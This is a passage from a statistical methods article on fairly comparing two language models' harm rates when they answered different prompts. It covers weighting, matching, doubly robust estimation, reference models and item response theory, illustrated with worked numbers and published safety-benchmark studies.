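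Adjustment makes the estimated gap somewhat less precise. Its standard error is now 1.6 points, compared with 1.26 under random assignment, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6.1 to +0.2 points. With only 1,000 prompts per model, the adjusted comparison favours B but doesn't quite rule out a tie.

When there are too many combinations of features to calculate a rate for each, standardisation needs a regression that predicts harm, and weighting needs one that predicts which model answered. A harm regression can be badly wrong about prompts that one model rarely received, and the evaluator can't tell from its output that it is extrapolating. Weighting makes the problem visible, because those prompts get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

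### Matching

In matching, the evaluator pairs each prompt with a similar one that the other model answered, then compares the outcomes. If the evaluator uses each prompt at most once, the example yields 200 blunt pairs and 200 disguised pairs. The gap is again −3 points, but the evaluator discards 1,200 of the 2,000 responses, and the standard error rises to 2.0 points.

These pairs form an even mix only by coincidence. If the evaluator instead finds a partner for every one of A's prompts, using some of B's prompts several times, the gap is −1.8 points, which is the answer for A's own mix. Finding a partner for every one of B's prompts gives −4.2 points. A matched comparison therefore has a target distribution even if nobody chose one, and the evaluator should state which prompts needed partners.

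Close matches become scarce as features are added, so analysts often match or group on the propensity score. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if a set of features is enough to remove the confounding, the propensity score computed from those features is enough too. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of chatbot users, estimates each user's score from language and behaviour with a logistic regression, sorts users into strata with similar scores, and compares, within each stratum, those who showed delusion-related language with those who didn't. Wide strata leave some confounding because users at the top and bottom of a stratum still differ.

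### Augmented inverse-probability weighting

Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) uses both regressions. Let m(B, x) be the predicted harm rate of B on prompts with features x. The estimate of B's harm rate over all n pooled prompts is

H(B) = (1/n) × Σ { m(B, x) + D × [Y − m(B, x)] / e(x) }

where D is 1 if B answered the prompt and 0 if A did, and Y is the judge's mark. The first term is standardisation. The second takes the prediction errors on the prompts B did answer, weights them up to represent all the prompts, and adds them back. For A, the formula uses m(A, x), 1 − D and 1 − e(x).

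The method is *doubly robust*. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) defines this as converging to the right answer if either the outcome regression or the propensity score is consistent.

- Suppose the harm regression ignores the kind of prompt and predicts 5.6% for every prompt to A and 12.2% for every prompt to B, while the propensities are correct. The correction adds 5.4 points to A's rate and takes 4.2 from B's, giving 11% and 8%.
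- Suppose instead that the harm regression is correct but the propensity is wrongly set to 0.5 for every prompt. The prediction errors sum to zero within each kind, so the correction is zero and the answer is still 11% and 8%.
- If both mistakes occur together, AIPW returns the raw 5.6% and 12.2%.

In practice both regressions are slightly wrong. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) show in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* that, for estimates of this form, the remaining error is an average of the outcome regression's error multiplied by the weight's error. Suppose the outcome regression predicts 16% for A's disguised prompts instead of 20%, and the weights on those prompts are a fifth too low. Standardisation alone and weighting alone then each give A a rate of 9% on the even mix. AIPW gives 10.6%, which reduces the error from 2 points to 0.4.

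This is why AIPW works with flexible machine-learning models, whose errors shrink slowly as the sample grows. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) requires the product of the two errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 prompts, errors of 10% each would multiply to 1%, which is the size of 1/√n. Each prompt's predictions must also come from regressions fitted without that prompt, or a flexible model will partly memorise the outcomes. Analysts meet this requirement by splitting the data into folds, which is called cross-fitting.

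Double robustness does not protect against a missing feature. If nobody recorded whether prompts were disguised, both regressions omit that feature, and AIPW is as biased as the simpler methods.

### Overlap and balance

All these methods need overlap, meaning that each kind of prompt in the target went to both models. If only B accepts images, the evaluator can't learn from the log how A would respond to a prompt with an image. The evaluator can leave such prompts out of the target and say so, or use a regression to extrapolate A's harm rate on them from its responses to other prompts.

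Near-failures of overlap are more common and easier to miss. A useful measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

A's 1,000 prompts, with weights of 1.25 and 5, have an effective sample size of 640. If the assignment had been more lopsided, with A getting 980 blunt and 20 disguised prompts and B the reverse, A's effective sample size would be only 78. A's estimated harm rate would then depend heavily on the 20 disguised prompts, which would each have a weight of 50.

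The evaluator should also check balance, meaning whether the weighted prompt sets resemble each other. In the example, disguised prompts made up 20% of A's set and 80% of B's before weighting, and 50% of both after. Analysts usually express these differences in standard deviations so that features on different scales are comparable, and many accept anything below 0.1. The difference before weighting was 1.5. It is also worth checking combinations of features, such as the average length of disguised prompts, because a propensity regression can balance each feature separately and still leave the combinations unbalanced. The evaluator can do all of this before looking at the harm rates.

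More features do not always help. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), each added feature makes it more plausible that no confounding is left, but makes overlap less plausible. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that if every propensity stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, the average difference between the groups' feature means can't exceed a bound that tightens as the number of features grows.

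The effective sample size can fall quickly as features are added. Suppose each of several unrelated yes-or-no features occurs in 60% of B's prompts and 40% of A's, and the evaluator reweights A's 1,000 prompts to match B's mix. The effective sample size is about 857 with one such feature, 214 with ten, and 46 with twenty, even though each feature alone only weakly predicts which model answered. This is another reason to prefer features that strongly predict harm, as recommended in the section on choosing features.

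One remedy is trimming, which drops prompts with extreme propensities, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. This makes the estimate less variable but limits it to prompts that either model might have received. If the dropped prompts are the dangerous ones, the trimmed estimate may be a poor substitute for the original target.

### Rare harms and repeated users

Every method is less reliable when harms are rare. In the running example, one more harmful response to a disguised prompt would raise A's adjusted rate by 0.25 points, four times as much as one more harmful response to a blunt prompt would. Having no harmful responses is worse, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. If A had responded harmlessly to all 200 of its disguised prompts, its true rate on them could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

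Weighting has an advantage when harmful responses are few, because the propensity regression has 1,000 prompts for each model to learn from, while the harm regression has only 178 harmful responses. If harms occur once in 10,000 responses, a harm regression with dozens of features cannot be fit reliably, but the rarity of harm does not affect the propensity regression. Still, no adjustment can make the weighted rate precise if it rests on a handful of harmful responses.

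Chat logs also contain many prompts from the same people, and like reworded templates, these make the amount of evidence look larger than it is. Suppose A's 200 disguised prompts came from ten users who sent 20 each, and the marks for any two prompts from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of A's rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what the ordinary formula gives, so the 200 prompts provide about as much evidence as 42 independent ones. The evaluator should therefore cluster standard errors by user.

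### Why an adjusted odds ratio can change without confounding

Harm is a yes-or-no outcome, so many analysts use logistic regression and report an odds ratio. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Adjusting for a feature can change an odds ratio even if the feature is unrelated to which model answered, a property called non-collapsibility.

Suppose two models each receive an even mix of two kinds of prompt. On one kind, the first model's harm rate is 20% and the second's is 50%. On the other, the rates are 50% and 80%. The odds ratio is 4 for both kinds, but the overall rates of 35% and 65% give an odds ratio of 3.4. Confounding doesn't explain the change, because both models receive the same mix of prompts. The difference in harm rates is 30 percentage points both overall and for each kind.

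The discrepancy is small when harm is rare. With an even mix sent to both A and B, the crude odds ratio is 0.70 and the one adjusted for the kind of prompt is about 0.68. Still, an analyst who takes any change in the odds ratio after adjustment as a sign of confounding will sometimes be wrong. Logistic regression can be used as a step in standardisation. The analyst uses it to predict each prompt's probability of harm with A and with B, averages each set of predictions over the target, and reports the difference between the averages.

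### The prompt text as a covariate

Labels such as directness describe a prompt only roughly, so an evaluator may prefer to adjust for the text itself, which is usually in the log. This normally means using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The evaluator then matches prompts with similar embeddings or includes the numbers in the two regressions.

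The full text of a prompt often shows which model answered it. Users may greet a model by name, and every prompt from one benchmark may share a template. If a propensity regression includes the greeting, nearly every score will be close to 0 or 1, leaving almost no comparable prompts across the two models, even though the greeting has no effect on harm. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a real absence of overlap. The process that produced the data may have given both groups the same relevant texts, but adjusting for every word obscures this overlap and inflates the variance. The paper proposes selecting a small set of words to adjust for.

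*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) addresses the same problem when estimating how an attribute of a text affects readers. Its method trains a representation that keeps the information needed to adjust for confounding and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap, then uses that representation in a cross-fitted, doubly robust estimate. For comparing models, a simpler first step is to delete names, templates and other text that shows where a prompt came from before computing the embedding.

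An embedding can also discard too much. Many embeddings mainly capture topic, so a blunt and a disguised request for the same thing may be close together. Matching on such an embedding would remove almost none of the confounding in the running example. It is therefore sensible to add a separate label for any feature known to matter, and to check that the weighted batches balance on it.

Even adjusting for the complete text of the prompt is not enough if the outcome is the user's own rating. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. The reader's taste affects both the choice and the rating, and the prompt may not reveal it. They prove that a small randomised experiment combined with replay is enough in this case. The experiment shows how users score a given response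 to a given prompt, and the replay shows which responses each model would give. The log then only reduces estimation error, and none of the six ways of using it that they tested was always the best. The proof covers single responses, not conversations in which the user's traits shape what the model sees next. This problem affects harm rates less than ratings, because an independent judge's mark doesn't depend on the user's taste.

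### Refusals in two public chat logs

Kireyev's RAW is a detailed example of adjusting for prompt text, although it measures how refusals affect whether users write again and doesn't estimate a difference in harm between models. Its conversations come from two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and date from 2023 to mid-2025, so the models are older ones such as Vicuna, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Kireyev divides the 354,127 conversations, which cover 15 models, into 19 cells, each consisting of one model on one pool of conversations.

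Within each cell he compares conversations that began with a refusal with those that began with an answer. He adjusts for 1,025 covariates: an embedding of the first message with 1,024 numbers, and a moderation score for how risky the message looks. The estimand is the effect on the conversations that the model actually refused. He computes it in four ways, each with a different weakness:

| Estimator | What it guards against | Main weakness |
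|---|---|---|
| Matching on the moderation score | Errors in the embedding or the propensity regression | Pairs prompts that have nothing in common but risk |
| Matching on embedding and score | Differences in content that the score misses | Uses few conversations |
| Cross-fitted AIPW | Waste of unmatched conversations | Extrapolates where overlap is poor |
| AIPW with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 | Extrapolation | Describes a narrower set of prompts |

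The AIPW estimate combines contributions from individual conversations. For example, one prompt appeared ten times in the largest cell, and GPT-4-Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. For one of the refusals, the outcome regression predicted a 29% chance that the user would have written again after an answer. The user left, so the conversation contributes −29 points. After the single answer, the regression predicted a 37% chance of another message, but that user also left. This suggests that the prediction was too high, so the conversation contributes a correction of about +37 points. Dividing the sum of all such contributions by the number of refusals gives an estimated effect of −13.4 points.

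Adjustment changed the estimates substantially in some cells. For Koala-13b, users wrote again 21 points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted effect was only 3 points. Most of the raw difference arose because the model refused risky prompts, and users who sent those prompts tended to leave early anyway. For GPT-4o-mini on the riskier pool, adjustment changed a raw difference of +2 points to about −5. Matching on the moderation score alone would have been misleading. It paired a request for a program to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve, and its estimates typically differed from AIPW's by 4.4 points, compared with about one point for the other two methods. That agreement is little evidence against hidden confounding, because all four methods assume there is none. Kireyev examines that assumption separately with Rosenbaum's sensitivity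 bound.

Six cells failed his inclusion tests, which required at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among them, and a confidence interval no wider than 12 points. Claude-1 had 375 refusals with an effective size of 79, and its interval was 57 points wide. Llama-2-13b-chat had plenty of refusals, but it refused 68% of risky prompts so predictably that few comparable answers remained. Its estimate was −24.5 points before trimming and −18.0 after. A comparison of two models would have the same problem if a router sent nearly all risky prompts to one of them.

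Accounting for repeated users changed several conclusions. Treating conversations as independent gave GPT-3.5-turbo an apparently clear effect of +8.2 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 10.3. Calculating the standard error by user made it 6.55 times larger and widened the interval to between −5.9 and 22.2. Across the 13 remaining cells, the number with a clear effect fell from ten to seven. Adding the date as a covariate moved the GPT-4-Turbo estimate by only about 0.1 points, even though the refusal rate in that cell tripled between November 2023 and March 2024. The text and risk score had apparently already captured the change.

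Chatbots respond partly at random, so chance probably decided some of the refusals in RAW. Most comparisons of two models lack this advantage. When users or companies choose the model, an evaluator can use Kireyev's estimators but can't cite this randomness as a reason to trust them.

### Tests against a known answer

Nobody knows the true effects in Kireyev's logs, so we can't check his estimates directly. Guerdan and colleagues built datasets where the truth was known. They estimated one system's average rating on a target set of conversations, using human ratings from a different set and from different sorts of people, some of whom dropped out. They added ratings from a language model told to judge as a person with given characteristics, and treated these as one more predictor.

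In the dataset built from PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, the rated conversations were about controversial topics and the target conversations were unguided. GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings for this dataset. In the dataset built from DICES, which has real human ratings of harmfulness, the rated conversations contained one type of harm and the target conversations contained several. Guerdan and colleagues turned each exchange into an embedding and compressed the embedding to 15 numbers. The table shows the share of trials in which a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

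| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome regression alone | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate regressions | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 93% | 86% |

On PRISM, weighting alone was off by 25 points on a scale from 1 to 100, while the unadjusted average was off by only 1.3. The best method estimates each weight in one step, because dividing one uncertain estimate by another can produce extreme values. On DICES, its intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. These data were partly simulated, and the recorded features were sufficient by design, so intervals from a real log deserve less trust.

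### Too few human labels for each kind of prompt

Standardisation needs a harm rate for each kind of prompt, and there may be too few human labels to estimate one. Cheaper signals, such as scores from a model judge, can help even if they are biased. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, collect the signals for every item and human labels for a random few. Their estimate for items of kind z is

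labelled average − β(z) × (signal average among labelled items − signal average among all items)

If the labelled items happen to have higher judge scores than the rest, and high scores tend to accompany correct answers, the formula lowers the estimate to compensate. The subtraction cancels any constant bias in the judge. The coefficient β(z) varies with the kind of item, so the judge's scores can have more weight where they are informative and nearly none elsewhere.

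Zhang and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks of 500 questions, with 50, 100 or 200 labels, and measured correctness rather than harm. On average, estimates from labels alone had 5.5 times the squared error of the new method and 2.6 times that of the best competing method. Some earlier methods that used the same signals did worse than labels alone.

Those gains are for estimating performance on the same 500 questions. For the wider population of questions, the paper's formula for the gain is 1 / [1 − (1 − π)R²], where π is the labelled share and R² is the share of the variation that the signals explain. With 200 of 500 questions labelled, the gain can't exceed 2.5. Comparing harm rates requires versions for the gap between two models and for a reweighted target, which the paper derives but doesn't test.

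### When the feature labels are wrong

So far the labels "blunt" and "disguised" have been correct. In practice a language model or a hurried person assigns them, and errors in labelling a confounder leave some of the confounding in place. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time, whichever model answered and whether or not the response was harmful. Then only 160 of A's 320 prompts labelled disguised really are disguised, compared with 640 of B's 680. B's prompts are therefore still much harder than A's, even when the evaluator compares only prompts with the same label.

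| Share of labels correct | A's adjusted rate | B's adjusted rate | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.0% | 8.0% | −3.0 |
| 95% | 9.6% | 9.1% | −0.4 |
| 90% | 8.5% | 10.0% | +1.5 |
| 80% | 7.0% | 11.1% | +4.1 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 5.6% | 12.2% | +6.6 |

A label that is 80% accurate removes only about a quarter of the bias. B still looks worse until about 94% of the labels are correct. A balance check does not reveal the remaining bias, because it compares the labels, which the evaluator has balanced perfectly.

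Kireyev had two model judges identify refusals, the treatment in his study, and they agreed on 89% of first responses. He notes that errors in recording the treatment, if unrelated to the outcome, would pull the estimated effect towards zero but couldn't reverse its sign. Random errors in a confounder's label can reverse the sign, as the table shows.

The usual correction starts with experts relabelling a random subsample. If they find that the labels are right 80% of the time for both kinds, the evaluator can reuse the formula that corrects a judge's errors. Here t, the share of disguised prompts labelled disguised, is 0.8, and f, the share of blunt prompts labelled disguised, is 0.2. If L of N prompts carry the disguised label, the number that are truly disguised is

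D = (L − 0.2 × N) / 0.6

For A, this gives (320 − 200) / 0.6 = 200 disguised prompts. About 35.2 of A's 56 harmful responses carry the disguised label, so the same formula gives (35.2 − 11.2) / 0.6 = 40 harmful responses to disguised prompts. A's harm rate is 40/200, or 20%, on disguised prompts, and the remaining counts give 2% on blunt ones. The same calculation for B gives 15% and 1%. With an even mix of disguised and blunt prompts, the harm rates are again 11% for A and 8% for B.

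The correction is sensitive to the estimated accuracy. A subsample of 250 prompts estimates an accuracy of 80% only to within about 5 points either way. If the evaluator believed the accuracy was 85%, the corrected rates would be 9.1% for A and 9.5% for B, and the ranking would still be wrong. The confidence interval has to include this uncertainty, and is often much wider as a result.

The experts' time is better spent relabelling the prompts behind all 178 harmful responses, plus a random sample of the other prompts, without seeing any responses. The rates depend heavily on the few harmful responses, so checking all of their prompts removes the largest source of error. The evaluator then weights the sampled prompts by the inverse of their sampling rate. If the experts check enough prompts from each model, the evaluator also no longer has to assume that the labels are equally accurate for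 both models, which may be false if one model's users write in a language that the labeller handles badly.

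## Adjusting for difficulty that was not recorded

The methods in the last section all need some record, even an inaccurate one, of what made the prompts hard. Suppose nobody sorted the example's prompts into blunt and disguised, and the evaluator has only the two harm rates, 5.6% for A and 12.2% for B. No analysis of those responses alone can show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from their prompts. That requires extra information, and the easiest way to get it is usually to have a third model answer both prompt sets.

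### Why the responses alone are not enough

The Rasch model, a standard way of scoring exams, describes each test-taker with one number and each question with another. For harm rates, let s_m be the safety of model m and d_j the difficulty of prompt j. Then

P(m responds harmfully to j) = logistic(d_j − s_m)

and d_j − s_m is the logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose A and B answered prompt sets with nothing in common. Pick any number c, add it to B's safety, and add it to the difficulty of every prompt B answered. For each of those prompts,

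(d_j + c) − (s_B + c) = d_j − s_B

so the predicted probability of harm is the same as before. The change leaves A and its prompts alone, so those predictions stay the same too. Any log the evaluator could have collected is exactly as likely under the new values as under the old ones, yet the safety gap s_B − s_A has grown by c. Because c can be any number, positive or negative, the data fit every possible gap equally well.

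In the example, the log odds of harm are −2.82 for A and −1.97 for B, a difference of 0.85. Even if all the prompts within a set are equally hard, B could be less safe by 0.85 and the sets equally hard, the models could be equally safe and B's prompts 0.85 harder, or B could be 0.4 safer and its prompts 1.25 harder. Repeated responses to each prompt would show how much difficulty varies within a set, but not which set is harder. More flexible statistical models have the same problem, since they include the Rasch model as a special case.

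### Random effects for prompts

Many analysts would treat difficulty as a random effect, which means assuming that the difficulties of all the prompts are drawn from one bell curve. The software then returns a single estimate of the gap with a confidence interval, but only because the shared curve gives both sets the same average difficulty, which is an assumption about c. In the example this assumption is false, and the analysis would conclude that B is less safe. If the analyst gives each set its own average, the difference between the averages can absorb any c, and the gap is again impossible to estimate.

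The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed random-effects models for AI evaluation. Its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For generalized accuracy, the random-effects models gave about the same estimates as simple averages, with narrower intervals. They also required more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

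All 22 models took the same benchmarks, so a hard set of questions could not put one model at a disadvantage. When each model has its own prompt set, the assumption that the sets are equally difficult on average determines the result, and that assumption cannot be tested from the responses. NIST's distinction still applies, since two prompt sets from different sources represent different populations of prompts and each harm rate generalizes to a different population.

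### Running a reference model on both sets

Suppose a third model, R, answers A's 1,000 prompts and B's 1,000 prompts. Its harm rate is 1.5% on blunt prompts and 17.5% on disguised ones, but the evaluator, who doesn't know which are which, sees only the totals:

A's prompts: 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 4.7%

B's prompts: 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 17.5% = 14.3%

R is the same model on both sets of prompts, so apart from chance the rise from 4.7% to 14.3% must come from the prompts. The trick with c no longer works, because making B's prompts harder by c would change the predictions for R on those prompts, and raising R's safety to compensate would make the predictions for R on A's prompts less accurate.

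| | A's prompts | B's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of the compared model | 5.6% (A) | 12.2% (B) |
| Odds of harm | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| Harm rate of the reference model | 4.7% | 14.3% |
| Odds of harm | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| Compared model's odds ÷ reference model's odds | 1.20 | 0.83 |

Dividing 1.20 by 0.83 gives an odds ratio of about 1.44, so A is more harmful. The true odds ratio is 1.50 on A's mix of prompts, 1.42 on the even mix and 1.41 on B's mix. The evaluator can also multiply B's odds by 1.44 to estimate how often A would have responded harmfully to B's prompts. The estimate is 16.7%, and the true figure is 16.4%.

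A reference model is useful when the evaluator can't rerun A and B, for example because both have been retired. It also helps when two developers can't share their users' conversations. Each could run the same open-weight model in-house on its own logs and publish only the resulting harm rate.

The reference model must be the same on both sides of the comparison, including its system prompt, sampling settings, judge and counting rule. A hosted model can change without notice. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, re-collected responses from one hosted model after two months and found that its scores had changed on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. Running the reference model from downloaded weights avoids this risk.

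Using four harm rates instead of two adds noise. If R answers each prompt once, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.44 runs from about 0.9 to 2.3. Averaging many of R's responses to each prompt would narrow the interval to about 1.05 to 2.0, which just excludes 1, the odds ratio for a tie.

The evaluator should divide odds rather than subtract percentages. Subtraction happens to work with this R. A is 0.9 points above it and B is 2.1 points below, so B comes out 3 points better. But a safer reference model, with harm rates of 1% on blunt prompts and 10% on disguised ones, would score 2.8% on A's set and 8.2% on B's. A would then be 2.8 points above the reference and B 4.0 points, so subtraction would wrongly make B look 1.2 points worse. Dividing odds with this safer model still favours B, by a factor of 1.32.

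### What the reference model has to share

The calculation assumes that each model's odds relative to R's would be the same on the other model's prompts. This is nearly true for A, whose ratio was 1.20 on its own prompts and would have been 1.18 on B's. The assumption fails if an unrecorded feature changes the ratio and is more common in one set of prompts than in the other. Disguise changes A's ratio slightly, from 1.34 on blunt prompts to 1.18 on disguised ones.

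The correction is useful only if the kinds of prompt that are harder for A and B are also harder for the reference model. If R had a harm rate of 10% on both kinds of prompt, it would score 10% on both sets. The evaluator would then conclude that the sets were equally difficult and that B's odds of harm were 2.3 times A's.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning when one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo. In 1997 Heiner Bucher and colleagues described how to compare the two drugs by dividing one trial's odds ratio by the other's. This is an *anchored* indirect comparison, with the placebo as the anchor. Features that only make patients sicker affect both arms of a trial and largely cancel. The main threat is effect modifiers, which are features that change how well a drug works relative to the placebo, when they are more common in one trial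 than in the other.

An *unanchored* comparison sets the results for drug A beside those for drug B without a common comparator. Technical Support Document 18, written in 2016 for NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the health service in England, says that such a comparison must account for every effect modifier and everything else that predicts the outcome, which it describes as very hard. The comparison of 5.6% with 12.2% is unanchored, as are the adjusted comparisons in the previous section. Evaluators have one advantage over doctors, because R answers the same prompts as A, whereas the patients on placebo are different people from those on the drug.

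### Shared prompts and test equating

Exam boards use statistical methods called test equating to make scores comparable across tests that differ in difficulty. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes the usual designs. If the groups taking two tests are equally able, any difference in scores comes from the tests. If the groups differ in ability, the board can include some of the same questions in both tests or, if that is impractical, adjust for covariates such as school grades.

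Shared prompts also solve the problem with c, because a prompt that both models answered has only one difficulty. In the Rasch model, however, only the shared prompts then provide evidence about the gap between A and B, because each of the other prompts adds one response and one unknown difficulty. If the two sets shared 100 prompts, half of them disguised, A would respond harmfully to about 11 and B to about 8. The standard error of that gap is about 4 points, too large to establish a 3-point difference. With a reference model, the comparison can use all 2,000 prompts.

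Equating with covariates assumes that students with the same covariates would have the same distribution of scores whichever group they were in. Vařejková and her co-authors study cases where a covariate is a score from a different test in each group. In their simulations, equating the covariate first reduced the bias, especially when its distribution differed between the groups and it was strongly correlated with the main score.

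The same problem arises when two developers grade the severity of their own prompts under different guidelines, since "high" in one set may mean "medium" in the other. Both developers can grade a shared sample of prompts and use those grades to convert between the two scales. This is safer than matching grades by percentile, which assumes that the two sets are equally severe when they may not be.

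### Item response models

With many reference models, an evaluator can estimate the difficulty of every prompt separately. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a simple average treats all the questions in a test as interchangeable. Item response theory, the family of methods to which the Rasch model belongs, drops that assumption. Its two-parameter version is

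P(m responds safely to j) = logistic[a_j × (θ_m − b_j)]

Here θ_m is the model's safety, and b_j is the prompt's difficulty, the level of safety at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The discrimination a_j measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The evaluator first estimates a_j and b_j from the responses of many models, then holds them fixed and finds the θ that best fits each new model's responses. The scores of two new models are therefore on the same scale even if the models answered different prompts.

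Suppose we knew the difficulty of each of the 2,000 prompts from earlier models' results, with R's odds on each kind of prompt as the starting point, and every prompt had the same discrimination. A's safety is the value at which the formula predicts 56 harmful responses to A's prompts, and B's is the value at which it predicts 122 to B's. The odds ratio between them is 1.48. This falls between the true ratios of 2.0 on blunt prompts and 1.4 on disguised ones because each model has a single score for both kinds.

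Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Discrimination varied about tenfold across prompts within every benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model on all eight. The Rasch model still did better on seven of the eight under a stricter criterion that penalises extra parameters, so the two-parameter model is not an obvious choice when data are scarce.

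Their analysis also shows why one difficulty score may not be enough. They estimated each model's safety on each benchmark and looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the variation in these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A separate analysis of individual prompts favoured two factors on one criterion, and they consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

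Benchmarks with the same stated purpose can measure different factors. Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three of those, including HarmBench, belong to the refusal strictness factor. AdvBench belongs to contextual harm and Do-Not-Answer to truthfulness. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01. If A's prompts came from HarmBench and B's from Do-Not-Answer, A's set would look easier relative to B's with a strict but untruthful reference model than with a truthful but permissive one. The choice of reference model could therefore change whether A or B is judged safer. The evaluator should link prompt sets only if they measure the same factor.

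The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks behind the contextual-harm factor, were also the only two scored by searching responses for set phrases.

### Evidence from adaptive tests

Adaptive tests give each model different prompts by design, so they test fairly directly whether difficulty scores make results from different prompts comparable. After each response, the test updates its estimate of the model's safety and selects the prompt that should be most informative at that level. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera's team found that using about ten prompts per model produced a ranking that correlated with the full ranking at 0.92 to 0.94. The models tested had not been used to estimate the prompts' difficulty.

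*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a ranking of ten held-out models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full test's ranking. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts reached a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000 prompts.

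These results are encouraging for ranking a wide range of models, some with a thousand times as many parameters as others, but they are weaker evidence about two models that are close together. Within each test, all the prompts also came from the same benchmark and went to the same judge, which is rarely true of two developers' prompt sets.

Evaluators can also estimate difficulties separately for several prompt sets, then link them through models that answered all the sets. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this for capability benchmarks in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They shift and stretch each set's scale until the shared models have the same average and spread on every set. In one test on science questions, they estimated difficulties without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then used those difficulties to predict the Mixtral models' accuracy. The average error was about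 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 3.3 for models from families included in the estimation. An increase of that size would be serious when comparing A and B, whose harm rates differ by only 3 points.

### Where difficulty scores fail

A prompt can be hard for one family of models and easy for another, even if the two families are equally safe overall. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured it on five capability benchmarks. They then ranked the models again using only the half of the questions that least favoured any family, while preserving the balance of topics and difficulty.

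Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the retained half was random. The fifth benchmark showed no such increase. No family gained on every benchmark, so an evaluator can't fix the problem by adjusting one family's results by a fixed amount.

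Red teaming makes this worse because testers look for the weaknesses of one particular model. In the earlier example of a pool with two halves, A fails only on prompts in the first half and B only on prompts in the second, although their true harm rates are equal. Suppose A's set contains only prompts on which A once failed, while B's set is a random sample of the pool. A's harm rate on a second run is 50% and B's is 25%. A reference model that fails on 25% of the prompts in each half would fail equally often on both sets, so the sets would appear equally difficult and A's odds of harm would come out three times B's. Using reference models from several developers can reveal such problems if some fail more often on A's set and others on B's, but this may not reveal a weakness that only A has.

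Difficulty must also be measured with models other than the two being compared. If an evaluator measured the difficulty of each set by the harm rate of the model that answered it, A's prompts would score 5.6% and B's 12.2%. Adjusting for those scores would always produce a tie. Averaging R's log odds on each set with those of the model that answered it would move the result part of the way toward a tie, shrinking the odds ratio from 1.44 to 1.20. An earlier version of A is also a poor reference model because it probably shares some of A's particular strengths and weaknesses.

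The last common failure is having too few models. Fonseca Rivera's team split their models into two halves and estimated discrimination in each. On AdvBench, the 25 prompts that discriminated most in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%. Correcting for extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Comparing two large prompt sets is less demanding, because errors in the difficulty of individual prompts tend to average out. But averaging does not make one reference model representative of others. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe a prompt only in relation to the models that answered it.

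### Difficulty predicted from the text

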